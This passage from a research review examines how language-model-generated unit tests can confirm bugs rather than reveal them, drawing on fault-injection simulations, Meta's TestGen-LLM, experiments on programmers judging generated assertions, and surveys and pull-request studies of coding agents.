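Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated a project that merges one faulty change after another. Each simulation started from one pull request and moved through the later ones, adding a randomly chosen fault and its bug-confirming test at each step where possible. Earlier faults stayed in place, and no two faults were in the same file. They then checked whether each test still confirmed its own fault when all the other faults were present. They ran 246 simulations, and the longest ended with 21 to 24 faults.

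In 44,974 checks, the other faults caused a test to stop accepting its own fault only 55 times. At the end, generated tests still confirmed between 83 and 92 percent of the injected faults. The projects' own tests individually detected 30 percent of the faults in SciPy, 14 percent in Qiskit and 21 percent in pandas. Some other faults coincided with test failures only when all the faults were present, so the researchers couldn't tell which fault was responsible. Counting all of these as detected would raise the rates to 57, 34 and 41 percent.

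Charoosaei and colleagues call this simulation "a deliberately adverse stress test" and do not present it as a model of how faults build up in practice. The researchers kept adding faults without repairing any, and they chose only faults for which the model had already written a bug-confirming test. The simulation did show that faults in different files seldom expose one another, so a project can't rely on a growing number of bugs to make the wrong tests fail.

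### How far the simulations apply to real projects

The injected faults were simple changes, such as replacing one arithmetic operation with another or altering a constant. Programmers also make more complicated mistakes, such as choosing the wrong algorithm, and these could affect tests differently. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the bug-revealing tests had caught obvious and unrealistic faults. The researchers had also excluded every fault that a model could not detect even when shown the correct code. For both reasons, they think the rate of bug-revealing tests would probably be lower than 2.4 to 4.8 percent for real bugs.

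The simulation also assumes that the developer accepts the faulty change and its tests without checking either. A reviewer might well question a test that expects a function to raise an error with its default settings. The results therefore describe the tests that would reach a reviewer, and fewer would enter a project if reviewers recognized some as wrong.

All the tests came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger model might recognize more faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that it could also be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test. The Java experiments partly support this concern, since reasoning made models more likely to assert the faulty result.

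The study can't separate the effect of showing the model faulty code from the effect of making it revise tests until they pass. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend a further experiment that doesn't require the tests to pass. The Copilot results from 2024 hint at what that experiment might show, but only for small programs whose purpose was fairly easy to infer.

### The case for keeping only passing tests

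*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that Meta designed to generate only regression tests. The tool adds tests to those that engineers have already written, and discards any new test that doesn't compile, fails on its first run, fails on any of five repeated runs or adds no coverage. The repeated runs remove tests whose results change when the code does not.

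Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may have found a bug. They discard it anyway because it more likely contains a wrong assertion, and an automatic tool without a test oracle can't determine which. The data from the three Python projects support this judgment. Even though every piece of code in that experiment contained a fault, 86 to 89 percent of the tests that failed on the faulty code also failed on the correct version. A developer investigating the failures would have had to examine seven to nine tests, on average, to find one that revealed the fault. On ordinary code, which is usually correct, the search would take longer.

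The ratio was much better for the student programs, where 27 percent of the tests that CoverAgent rejected and 63 percent of those that CoverUp rejected passed on the reference solution. Failing tests may therefore be worth a developer's time when the code is small and its purpose is clear. Discarding them is easier to defend for a company with tens of millions of lines of code.

When Meta used TestGen-LLM in late 2023, only about 4 percent of the tool's more than 32,000 attempts produced a test that passed every filter. These tests improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes (files that group related tests) Meta applied it to, and engineers accepted 73 percent of the improvements. If the tool had sent them everything it generated, they would probably have stopped reading its suggestions.

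The remaining tests help catch accidental changes, because most working code does what it should most of the time. For Meta's first large trial, engineers chose parts of Instagram they had recently reorganized. Reorganizing code is supposed to leave its behavior unchanged, so the current behavior is then often the best available source of expected results. Even when the behavior is wrong, users or other programs may depend on it, as Michael Feathers argued about old systems.

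Defenders of such tests can also argue that a bug-confirming test works as intended when it fails after a repair, because the failure alerts the programmer that the program's behavior has changed. Somebody who has just fixed the leap-year function will see a test that expects `True` for 1900, recognize the old bug and correct the expected value. This may take only a minute, whereas an unnoticed accidental change could affect every user of the program.

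Bug-confirming tests may also be a small minority in practice. Suppose one change in ten contains a fault that the project's tests miss, and a pass-only filter keeps the same number of tests for every change. With the shares calculated above for the three Python projects, 1 to 3 percent of the tests it keeps would confirm a bug. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a team could reasonably accept some wrong tests to get many useful ones.

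### When the recorded behavior is wrong

The argument that a failing test prompts a useful decision holds only if the programmer can tell whether the code or the test is wrong. This is easy for leap years but much harder for an unfamiliar calculation in a large project. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that the programmer may have to study recent changes to both the code and its tests. A programmer who trusts the test may undo a correct repair, as could a coding agent told to make all the tests pass.

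A bug-confirming test can also do harm before anyone attempts a repair. It increases coverage, so the faulty lines appear to have been tested. Tools such as CoverUp and TestGen-LLM look for code that lacks coverage, so they are less likely to generate more tests for these lines once a test executes them.

Meta's results don't show how often either problem occurred. Alshahwan and colleagues give reasons for five of the rejected tests. Two had no assertion, two checked more than one thing, and one tested a trivial method. None of the five had a wrong expected value, but we can't tell from this whether engineers compared the expected values with the intended behavior. The paper measures success by coverage and acceptance, and a test that confirms a bug could do well on both.

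The case for recording current behavior is much stronger for code that people already use than for new code. In the three Python projects, nearly all the bug-confirming tests recorded behavior that the latest change had introduced, so no user could yet depend on it. At that stage, a failing test might be the last warning before the project adopts the bug, which is why some researchers have tried generating tests designed to fail on new changes. A filter that keeps only passing tests treats long-established functions and newly generated ones the same way.

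## Experiments with programmers: can people spot a wrong assertion?

After a pass-only filter removes the failing tests, the main safeguard against a bug-confirming test is a programmer who reads it and notices that the expected value is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two co-authors, 2026) reports an experiment on a closely related task, in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions that language models had written. The programmers recognized about three quarters of the correct assertions but only about half of the incorrect ones.

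These assertions were *postconditions*, statements about a function's result that should hold for every valid input. A unit test of the leap-year function checks a single year, such as 1900, while a postcondition would state the calendar rule for all years.

### Fifty-two assertions

The experiment used 26 functions from HumanEval. For each function, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study led by co-author Madeline Endres. An assertion counts as incorrect if it fails for at least one valid input even though the function gives the right answer, and as correct otherwise.

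Each participant received the code for ten functions, along with a written description and one of the two assertions for each. The researchers told participants to assume that the code was correct. Participants decided whether the assertion described the function accurately, rated how fully it covered the function's behavior, and gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. Most assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them, and some of these comments were deliberately inaccurate.

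The researchers recruited participants through three large public universities in the United States and through contacts at software companies. Two thirds of the participants were professional developers, and their average age was 27. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check and discarded answers given in under 20 seconds, which left 719 judgments.

### An assertion that nine in ten accepted

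One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. With clearer variable names, the incorrect assertion about its result was:

```
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion keeps each element of the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then sorts these elements and checks that they match the result.

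The condition that looks as if it removes repeats is wrong because it counts them in the result, which never has any, instead of in the first list. Suppose the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result. It then compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and fails.

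Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this incorrect assertion rejected it, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one accepted it. The description of `common` included two worked examples, but they wouldn't have helped participants spot the error. The incorrect assertion fails only when the first list repeats an element that the lists share, and neither example has such a repeat.

This function had the most lopsided results of the 26, and each assertion received only about 14 judgments on average, so the 10 percent is probably one or two people. The pattern reversed for at least one function, `match_parens`, where 82 percent rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18 percent accepted the correct one.

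### Accuracy, confidence and time

Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 73.9 percent of the correct assertions and 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. The odds of a right judgment were nearly three times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones. Random guessing would have caught about as many of the incorrect assertions but would also have rejected half of the correct ones.

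Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. A team therefore couldn't find the doubtful assertions by asking reviewers how confident they were.

Participants took 97 seconds on average when they accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they rejected one. For correct assertions, the times hardly differed, at 103 seconds for right judgments and 108 for wrong ones. Kaufman and Murali conclude that finding an error takes effort and that people often accept a plausible assertion quickly. But participants may have spent some of the extra 26 seconds confirming a problem they had already noticed, so telling reviewers to spend longer on each assertion might not help much.

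Programming experience, Python skill, practice writing assertions and use of language models did not predict accuracy. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about programmers who have reviewed code for decades.

Participants' ratings of how much an assertion covered were slightly more informative. Among correct assertions, those rated higher tended to catch more injected faults, but the correlation was only 0.18. Participants also rated correct assertions higher on average than incorrect ones (2.66 compared with 2.35).

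### Explanations did not help

Coding assistants routinely explain what they write, and the researchers had designed the experiment to find out whether such explanations help reviewers. Before collecting the data, they registered the prediction that comments would improve accuracy, depending on their quality. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds:

- an exact comment, which matched the assertion
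- an over-specified comment, which added a requirement that the assertion did not check
- an under-specified comment, which left out a requirement that the assertion did check
- an incorrect comment, which both added and left out requirements

Comments did not help overall, and even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comments. Participants who saw an exact comment spent about 20 seconds longer on the assertion than those who saw none.

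Under-specified comments seem to have done some harm. One such comment for `common` said that the result contains sorted elements from both lists but did not mention repeats. Participants judged 54.3 percent of assertions correctly with under-specified comments and 62.7 percent with no comment, a difference the researchers describe as anecdotal. The statistically significant drop was from exact comments to under-specified ones. Participants were also more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99).

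The evidence for lower accuracy is fairly weak, because the *p*-value was 0.037 and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The lack of any benefit from exact comments matters more in practice, because an assistant's explanation of an assertion can be no better than an exact comment. Such a comment accurately restates what the assertion checks, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the assertion checks the right thing.

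### How programmers checked the assertions

To find out how people make these judgments, the researchers asked ten other programmers, seven professionals and three students, to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The five functions were the three with the largest gaps between the two assertions and the two with the smallest. Every assertion had an exact comment.

Participants often compared the assertion with the function one requirement at a time. This worked well when an assertion left something out. For example, the function `any_int` requires its inputs to be integers, and one participant noticed that the incorrect assertion didn't check this.

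Comparing the assertion with each requirement works less well for `common`, because every phrase in the description seems to have a counterpart in the assertion. "Sorted" matches `sorted`, "common" matches `x in second`, and "unique" matches a count of 1. People notice the error only when they work through an input with a repeated element.

Another example in the paper has the same weakness. The function `has_close_elements` reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion skips pairs with equal values, when it should only avoid comparing a list item with itself. For a list containing 2.0 twice, the function correctly returns `True`, but the assertion finds no close pair and fails. A reader can easily take "not equal" to mean "not the same item".

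Participants looked for inputs that would break an assertion, but usually only after they already suspected it was wrong. They used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier impression. They were less likely to check an assertion this way if it looked right at first.

Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. Of the other 38, 4 were wrong. This doesn't show that intuition caused the mistakes, because the numbers are small and people may rely on intuition when an assertion is hard to understand. The pattern is consistent with the results for response times, where quick acceptance was often wrong.

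### What such a review achieves

Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions, 10 percent of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts and rejects them at the rates measured in the main experiment:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct assertions** | 665 | 235 | 900 |
| **Wrong assertions** | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| **All assertions** | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches about half of the wrong assertions, but 7.1 percent of the accepted ones are still wrong:

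```
wrong share of accepted assertions
  = (0.10 × 0.510) / (0.10 × 0.510 + 0.90 × 0.739)
  = 0.0510 / 0.7161
  = 7.1%
```

The share falls so little because the reviewer also rejects 235 correct assertions, nearly five for every wrong one. If the programmer tries to repair the rejected assertions instead of deleting them, some of the correct ones could become wrong.

The reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by 0.739/0.510, or about 1.45. This is only slightly more than the 1.33 calculated earlier for a program that passes tests with a 25 percent detection rate. In the simulated history of pandas, 29 percent of the tests that a pass-only filter would have kept confirmed a bug. A review with these error rates would reduce that share only to 22 percent.

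A second reviewer would be of limited help, because people tend to fail on the same difficult cases even when they never communicate, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. If both reviewers had to approve each assertion and their mistakes were independent, the share of wrong assertions would fall from 10 percent to about 5. But if nine in ten programmers accept the incorrect assertion about `common`, two reviewers will both accept it about 81 percent of the time.

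### How far the result applies to bug-confirming tests

The participants worked with correct code, so they could in principle have found every incorrect assertion by comparing it with the code. That comparison would not expose a bug-confirming test, because the test agrees with the faulty code. A reviewer has to consult the function's purpose to see that both are wrong.

This suggests that programmers might do even worse with bug-confirming tests. But a unit test is often much easier to understand than a postcondition. Anyone who knows the calendar rule can see that 1900 should not be a leap year, without working out what a line of code does for every possible input. Programmers at work can also run an assertion on a few inputs, although this wouldn't expose an expected value copied from the code. The rate for bug-confirming tests could therefore be higher or lower than 49 percent.

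The choice of assertions may also have affected the result. The researchers used only functions for which the models had written both a correct and an incorrect assertion, and they removed any that were trivial or very long. The remaining mistakes were plausible and came from models that are now several years old. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the ones they do make could be just as hard to notice. Kaufman and Murali expect their results to apply to newer models because the experiment concerns human understanding, but they did not test this.

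The main finding was also exploratory. The researchers had registered predictions about comments, and they noticed the large difference between correct and incorrect assertions only during early analysis. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it still needs confirmation because it was not predicted.

The experiment can't show why people accepted so many incorrect assertions. They may have deferred to the model, or errors in dense logical statements may be hard to find. Having the same programmers also judge human-written assertions could help separate these explanations, but the experiment included none.

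### Judging generated properties before language models

*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) found much the same difference without a language model. In the experiment, 30 students in South Korea judged statements that a tool called Daikon had inferred about Java programs. Daikon observes a program as it runs and proposes statements that held every time, such as that a certain value is never negative. Some of these statements are false in general, because they fail in runs that Daikon didn't observe.

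Eleven graduate students at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University took part. Each received one of three Java classes on paper, with between 84 and 127 generated properties to classify. The table shows the range of average scores across the three classes, alongside the results from 2026:

| | Correct statements recognized | Incorrect statements recognized |
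|---|---|---|
| **KAIST, 2012** | 71–91% | 46–74% |
| **Kyungpook, 2012** | 68–75% | 41–60% |
| **Kaufman and Murali, 2026** | 74% | 49% |

In both 2012 groups, the students were significantly better at recognizing correct properties than incorrect ones. This supports the exploratory result from 2026 and shows that people can fail to recognize incorrect properties without deferring to a language model. But the students may have deferred to Daikon, so the comparison doesn't rule out trust in automatic tools as a cause.

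Staats and colleagues had told the students to assume that the programs were correct, because they would otherwise have had to decide whether each generated property matched what the program *should* do, which would have complicated the experiment. The researchers presented the task as regression testing, where "the program should do what it already does". Both experiments therefore avoided the judgment that somebody needs to make when code produces a wrong answer and the test asserts that same answer.

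In the 2012 experiment, neither professional experience nor grades predicted accuracy in classifying properties, and the smallest program's properties were not clearly easier to classify. But the students who correctly classified the hardest properties generally did better overall, so some people are evidently more skilled at this task. An earlier study had concluded that removing incorrect properties was fairly easy, but its participants had a checking tool to help them.

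### Correcting generated tests of faulty code

The experiments by Fraser and colleagues come closest to what a programmer faces when given a bug-confirming test. Participants had one hour to test a Java class containing five injected faults, with documentation describing what the class should do. Some wrote tests by hand, while others started with tests that EvoSuite had generated from the faulty class, so the assertions recorded its behavior, including the faults. EvoSuite users were instructed to edit the tests so that they would fail wherever they revealed a fault.

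EvoSuite's inputs gave its users a good chance of finding the faults. In the first experiment, the initial tests for each of the three classes would have revealed an average of 2.6 to 3 of the five faults if the participants had corrected the wrong assertions. They did well only on `Rational`, a class for fractions, where they found about two faults. They found an average of 0.38 on `Option`, which handles command-line options, and each found exactly one on `DocType`, which represents part of an XML document.

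The researchers ran everyone's final tests on the correct version of each class. Any test that failed had a wrong expectation and was either bug-confirming or invalid. The average numbers of such tests per participant were:

| | EvoSuite, first experiment | By hand, first experiment | EvoSuite, second experiment | By hand, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option** | 8.5 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
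| **Rational** | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| **DocType** | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| **ArrayIntList** | – | – | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The researchers had expected the EvoSuite users to correct these wrong tests over the hour. In the first experiment, the average number of wrong tests stayed roughly constant, rising slightly. In the second, some participants did reduce the number. People who wrote their own tests made almost as many mistakes as EvoSuite users on two classes and more on `Rational`. Only the difference for `Option` was statistically significant, partly because EvoSuite users had many more tests of that class.

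In the first experiment, a configuration error prevented EvoSuite from loading a file that `DocType` needed, so it generated many tests that expected the resulting error. These tests failed when participants ran them, because the file loaded normally for them. None of the participants noticed the cause, and most misplaced their trust in the tests, spending much of their time trying to use them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote similar tests in the simulated project histories.

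Checking the generated tests also took time that participants could have spent writing their own. For `Rational`, EvoSuite users needed 20 to 30 minutes to understand the tests, or about three minutes per test, before they began making substantial changes. The number of faults they found correlated positively with the number of tests they added themselves (0.72) and negatively with the number of generated tests they left unchanged (−0.50). Fraser and colleagues concluded that testers tend to stay close to the starting point the tool gives them.

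EvoSuite appeared to help with one class in the second experiment. Its users found an average of 0.75 faults in `ArrayIntList`, a class for lists of numbers, compared with 0.08 for people testing by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. The faults had broken the class so badly that adding an element immediately caused an error. The researchers suggest that people struggled to use such a class at all, while EvoSuite tried different calls without relying on any assumption about how a list should work.

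### Tests that look as if a person wrote them

EvoSuite's tests are hard to read, which may explain part of the difficulty its users had. Tests written by language models look much more familiar. In *No More Manual Tests?*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write tests for 1,000 Java methods. About 58 percent of the tests did not compile, and 17 percent compiled but failed, mostly because of incorrect assertions. The remaining 24.8 percent passed.

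The researchers then asked participants to compare these passing tests with developers' tests. Participants rated ChatGPT's tests as about as readable and sometimes preferred them. Yuan and colleagues describe the passing tests as correct, but they selected tests by whether they passed, so some could have been bug-confirming.

Readable tests should be easier to check, because a reviewer can quickly see the input and expected value. They may also look more trustworthy than they are, since a test with clear names and tidy formatting can still expect the wrong value. The ratings don't show which effect is stronger. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) reports a favorable comparison for a newer model, using four methods, two of them based on injected faults. Those methods measure the tests, not whether a reviewer would spot a wrong one.

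### Testing with an assistant's help

The most favorable results come from an experiment in which people used language models to look for bugs. Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, repeated a test-writing exercise they had first run more than a decade earlier. Thirty master's students, most of whom also worked part-time in software or related fields, had an hour to find defects in a Java library of about 2,800 lines. They could use any assistant they liked, and most chose ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The researchers compared them with 48 students who had tested the same library by hand in the original experiment:

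| Average per participant | With a language model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests written** | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| **Branch coverage** | 26% | 16% |
| **Defects found** | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| **Tests that failed on the defect-free library** | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The students with assistants found about 75 percent more defects. They also wrote nearly twice as many tests that were wrong about how the library should behave, but this was because they wrote more tests overall. About 8.6 percent of their tests were wrong in this way, compared with 10 percent of the tests written by hand. One student submitted 31 tests that covered none of the library because they tested similar classes that come with Java.

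The comparison has two weaknesses. The groups took part more than ten years apart, so they may have differed in training and experience as well as tools. The students in the newer experiment could also withhold their results, and three did. If those students had performed badly, the group's average would look better than it should. Ramler and colleagues therefore also compared the ten most successful students in each group. The ten with assistants found 31 different defects between them, compared with 24 for the ten without.

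The design of the exercise may explain why assistants helped here when EvoSuite had not. The students received the library's documentation and compiled files but not its source code, so a language model couldn't copy expected results from faulty code. It had to derive them from the documentation or from patterns learned from similar Java classes. The students also had to submit a failing test for each defect they found, which gave them a reason to keep tests that failed. Generated tests should be most useful under these two conditions, although many other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the result.

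Other recent studies of students measure success by the share of injected faults that tests catch. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students working with generative AI wrote tests that caught an average of 89 percent of these faults, compared with 79 percent for developers in an earlier study by Aniche and colleagues. Because the groups were in separate studies, the difference may not be due to the AI.

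*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compares students who used AI-generated tests with students who used TestCompass, a tool that recommends what to test but leaves the student to write the tests. The two groups' tests showed no statistically significant difference in correctness or in the number of injected faults they caught. A real difference could still exist, and catching injected faults doesn't show that a test would reveal a bug already in the code. Still, the result suggests that students may be able to use an assistant's ideas about what to test without accepting its expected values.

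## Surveys and field records: how passing tests come to count as verification

The programmers in these experiments knew that their task was to look for mistakes. At work, a developer can accept a generated test without reading it, and a passing result gives them little reason to read it. Surveys cover how carefully developers say they check AI-generated work, while project records show which tests they accepted. Neither source shows how often developers accept tests that confirm bugs, but together they give some idea of how easily it could happen.

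### What developers say about checking

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96 percent of the developers surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers online in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the previous year. The company sells a code-checking tool, SonarQube, which the report calls "the essential verification layer for AI code", so the company has a commercial interest in finding that developers check too little.

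Both figures depend on how Sonar counted the answers. Respondents rated their agreement with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" on a five-point scale. The 96 percent who lack full trust are all those who did not completely agree, including those who somewhat agreed. On the same scale, 48 percent completely agreed with "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 27 percent somewhat agreed and 14 percent disagreed.

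Some press coverage missed this distinction. According to the headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*, nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, and 38 percent say this is because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar's figures support neither claim. Nearly half of developers said they don't always check the code, which doesn't mean they never do. The 38 percent said AI-generated code takes more effort to review, but not that they skipped the review for that reason. Another 27 percent said it takes less effort.

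The survey doesn't define "check", which is a larger problem for our question. Developers who read the code, try it out or only run tests that the same assistant wrote could all honestly say they check it every time. This matters because 75 percent of respondents said their team or company uses AI to generate tests.

Developers can also misjudge their own work. An essay published by O'Reilly recounts an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research organization, in which open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 percent faster. METR's later data pointed to a speedup, but the original mismatch is a reason not to treat surveys as records of what people do.

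### Trust in generated tests

Sonar asked about AI-generated code in general, while *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked about tests specifically. Among respondents who had used a language model to write tests, 25 percent said they reviewed generated tests differently from human-written ones, and more strictly. For ordinary code, 40 percent reported a difference. Respondents were also more likely to trust models to write tests (75 percent) than to write code (52.9 percent).

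This could mean that developers are less wary of generated tests than of generated code, but the survey is too small to establish that. Khati and colleagues received only 25 valid responses, 40 percent of them from students, so the 25 percent who reviewed tests differently were at most six people.

Some respondents, mostly novices, measured their trust by how likely they were to accept a model's output without fully understanding it. For them, greater trust means less checking almost by definition. But Khati and colleagues also cite a study of code suggestions in which developers were significantly less likely to accept a suggestion while editing a test file. The suggestions may have suited the tests poorly, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about inferring behavior from stated trust.

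### Accounts of vibe coding

*Vibe coding* means building software by describing it to a language model and reading little of the resulting code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term in early 2025. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 sources on the subject from outside academic publishing, known as grey literature, such as blog posts, forum discussions and news articles. The review extracted 132 accounts of whether and how people checked their code.

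The same researchers later ran a survey, which Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) describe in *From Prompting to Verification*. It had 162 participants, divided equally among professional developers, novices and people without programming training. They rated similar practices from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table compares the review with the median answers of the 54 professionals:

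| Practice | Share of accounts in the review | Median rating by professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **Skipping checks** | 36% | 2 |
| **Testing or editing by hand** | 29% | 4 |
| **Trusting the code without checking** | 18% | 3 |
| **Handing checks back to the AI** | 10% | 4 |
| **Prompting again instead of debugging** | 5% | 3 |
| **Running the code to see if it works** | 2% | 4 |

The two columns measure different things, but comparing them is still useful. The review rarely mentions running the code to see if it works, perhaps because this is too ordinary to write about, yet professionals typically agreed that they do it. Skipping checks is the most common practice in the review, but most professionals denied doing it.

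The review's percentages also can't show how common each practice is among vibe coders. Fawzy and colleagues counted accounts rather than people, and included comments about what other people do. They searched for sources that described minimal testing or review, and excluded those about experienced developers who checked their code carefully. A later review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), nevertheless reports that 36 percent of practitioners skip quality assurance, though it notes that the original review measures outcomes only through people's perceptions.

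The survey better shows how people combine these practices. Professionals, novices and people without training all had a median of 4 both for testing by hand and for handing checks back to the AI, so many participants probably do both. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, close to Sonar's 48 percent. People who spent more time programming without AI reported checking more often, even after the researchers accounted for how much participants vibe coded.

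Fawzy and colleagues propose a gap between perception and action, because all three groups were similarly aware that generated code can look right and be wrong, but handled errors differently. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not observe anyone at work. Handing checks back to the AI is the practice most relevant to bug-confirming tests, because the same model then both writes the code and judges whether it is correct. The survey doesn't show how often participants did this by asking for unit tests.

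### Tests in pull requests by coding agents

Pull requests provide evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that coding agents' pull requests included tests more often over time. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents changed tests in 49.6 percent of the pull requests that altered code under test.

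Human developers, not only agents, change code without testing it. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, cite an earlier study of 61 open-source Java projects. In half of them, fewer than a quarter of the bug fixes came with changes to tests.

Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests that contained traces of AI agents with those that did not. Their sample was 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 contained traces. Across all projects, 60.1 percent of the pull requests with agent traces changed test code, compared with 59.4 percent of the others.

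The near tie is misleading because some projects use agents much more than others, and projects also differ in how much they test. Among pull requests of similar size within the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests as for human-authored ones. In a project where half of the human-authored pull requests change tests, about 62 percent of the agent-supported ones would.

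Agent-supported pull requests were also more likely to add tests but less likely to modify or delete existing ones. A wrong expected value stays in a project until somebody edits or removes the test, so this pattern could let bug-confirming tests accumulate. But the data don't show which of the unchanged tests needed correcting.

In a benchmark by Shang and colleagues, which Milanese and colleagues describe, three coding agents could repair tests that failed after a change to the code. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behavior, because they relied on failures to identify what needed attention. This suggests one reason for concern about bug-confirming tests, which also give an agent no failure to investigate until someone repairs the bug.

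### What the agents' tests assert

A pull request can include a test file that checks almost nothing. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files from five coding agents, covering December 2024 to July 2025. A program searched the added lines for assertions and classified 80.2 percent of the sets as having a weak check or none. These sets contained at most one of the following:

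- a check that a result exists
- an assertion that a condition is true or false
- a check that the code called another function
- a comparison with a saved copy of earlier output

Strong checks compared a result with a specific value, or tested for an error, a type or the presence of an item.

The 80.2 percent figure overstates how many test files lack strong checks, because an agent may have edited a few lines in a file that already had good assertions. Newly created files avoid this problem, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI's Codex to 67 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex also produced 65 percent of the pull requests, so the overall figure depends heavily on how that one agent performed in mid-2025.

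A check that is strong by this definition can still confirm a bug. The leap-year test that expects `True` for 1900 would count as strong because it compares a result with a specific value. The bug-revealing test of `StringUtils.equals` would count as weak because it only asserts that a condition is true. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects whether an equality check exists but not whether it checks the right thing.

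The study also has no human-written tests for comparison. Milanese and colleagues did compare the two, and found that the odds of having an oracle were 1.71 times as high for tests added by agent-supported pull requests. They also cite a study by Alves and Teixeira that found broadly similar assertion quality in pull requests written by people, agents or both. Agents write many tests that check little or nothing, but there is no good evidence that they do so more often than people.

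### Do reviewers question the tests?

Haque and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were merged at largely similar rates with and without tests. If reviewers took the presence of tests as proof that code works, we might expect them to merge more of the pull requests that include tests. But those pull requests also tended to be larger, which could have hidden such an effect.

Banik and colleagues found that projects merged 59.7 percent of the pull requests with the strongest checks and 72.6 percent of those with only weak checks. The strongly tested pull requests added about four times as much code and came from more popular projects. After the researchers adjusted for size, popularity and several other differences, the odds of merging were 1.28 times as high for pull requests with the strongest checks. Reviewers may have valued the better tests, but developers who get good tests from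 an agent may also prepare better pull requests in other ways.

Pull requests with the strongest checks received 2.4 times as much review activity, measured in reviews and comments. Even among small pull requests, they received 1.7 times as much. These counts show that people discussed the pull requests, but not whether they discussed the tests. A question about why 1900 should be a leap year counts the same as a request for a shorter variable name.

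None of these field studies ran the agents' tests on both a faulty and a repaired version of the code, so they can't identify which tests confirmed bugs. Milanese and colleagues included only merged pull requests, so their sample excludes any that reviewers rejected because of a wrong test.

None of these sources also documents a case in which a developer accepted a bug-confirming test and the bug then reached users. Documenting one would require a record of the original code and test, evidence that a model wrote the test, and a later repair that forced someone to change the expected value. Developers have little reason to record all this when they fix a bug, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence of how often this happens. Researchers could search for candidates among repairs that reverse an assertion in an agent-written test.

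### Why a passing result may seem sufficient

Researchers and practitioners have proposed several reasons why developers rely on passing tests, though none of these studies tested them against each other.

One explanation is that a green result is much quicker to read than a test. To judge the leap-year test, a reviewer has to recall the calendar rule and apply it to 1900, but they can read a row of green check marks without thinking about leap years. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues fits this explanation, because all three groups typically agreed that they run code to see if it works. Their earlier review suggests that quick success also creates false confidence. Neither study compared people who saw passing tests with people who did not, so we don't know how much the green result itself reduces checking.

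Coverage targets could also encourage teams to accumulate tests without examining them. In Sonar's survey, 53 percent of respondents named better test coverage and debugging as a benefit of AI for their team, and coverage rises whether or not the new tests check for the right results. But Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents' tests increased coverage of the changed code in only 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5 percent of the Python ones. If coverage targets drive agents' testing, agents often miss them. The studies don't record which projects had coverage targets.

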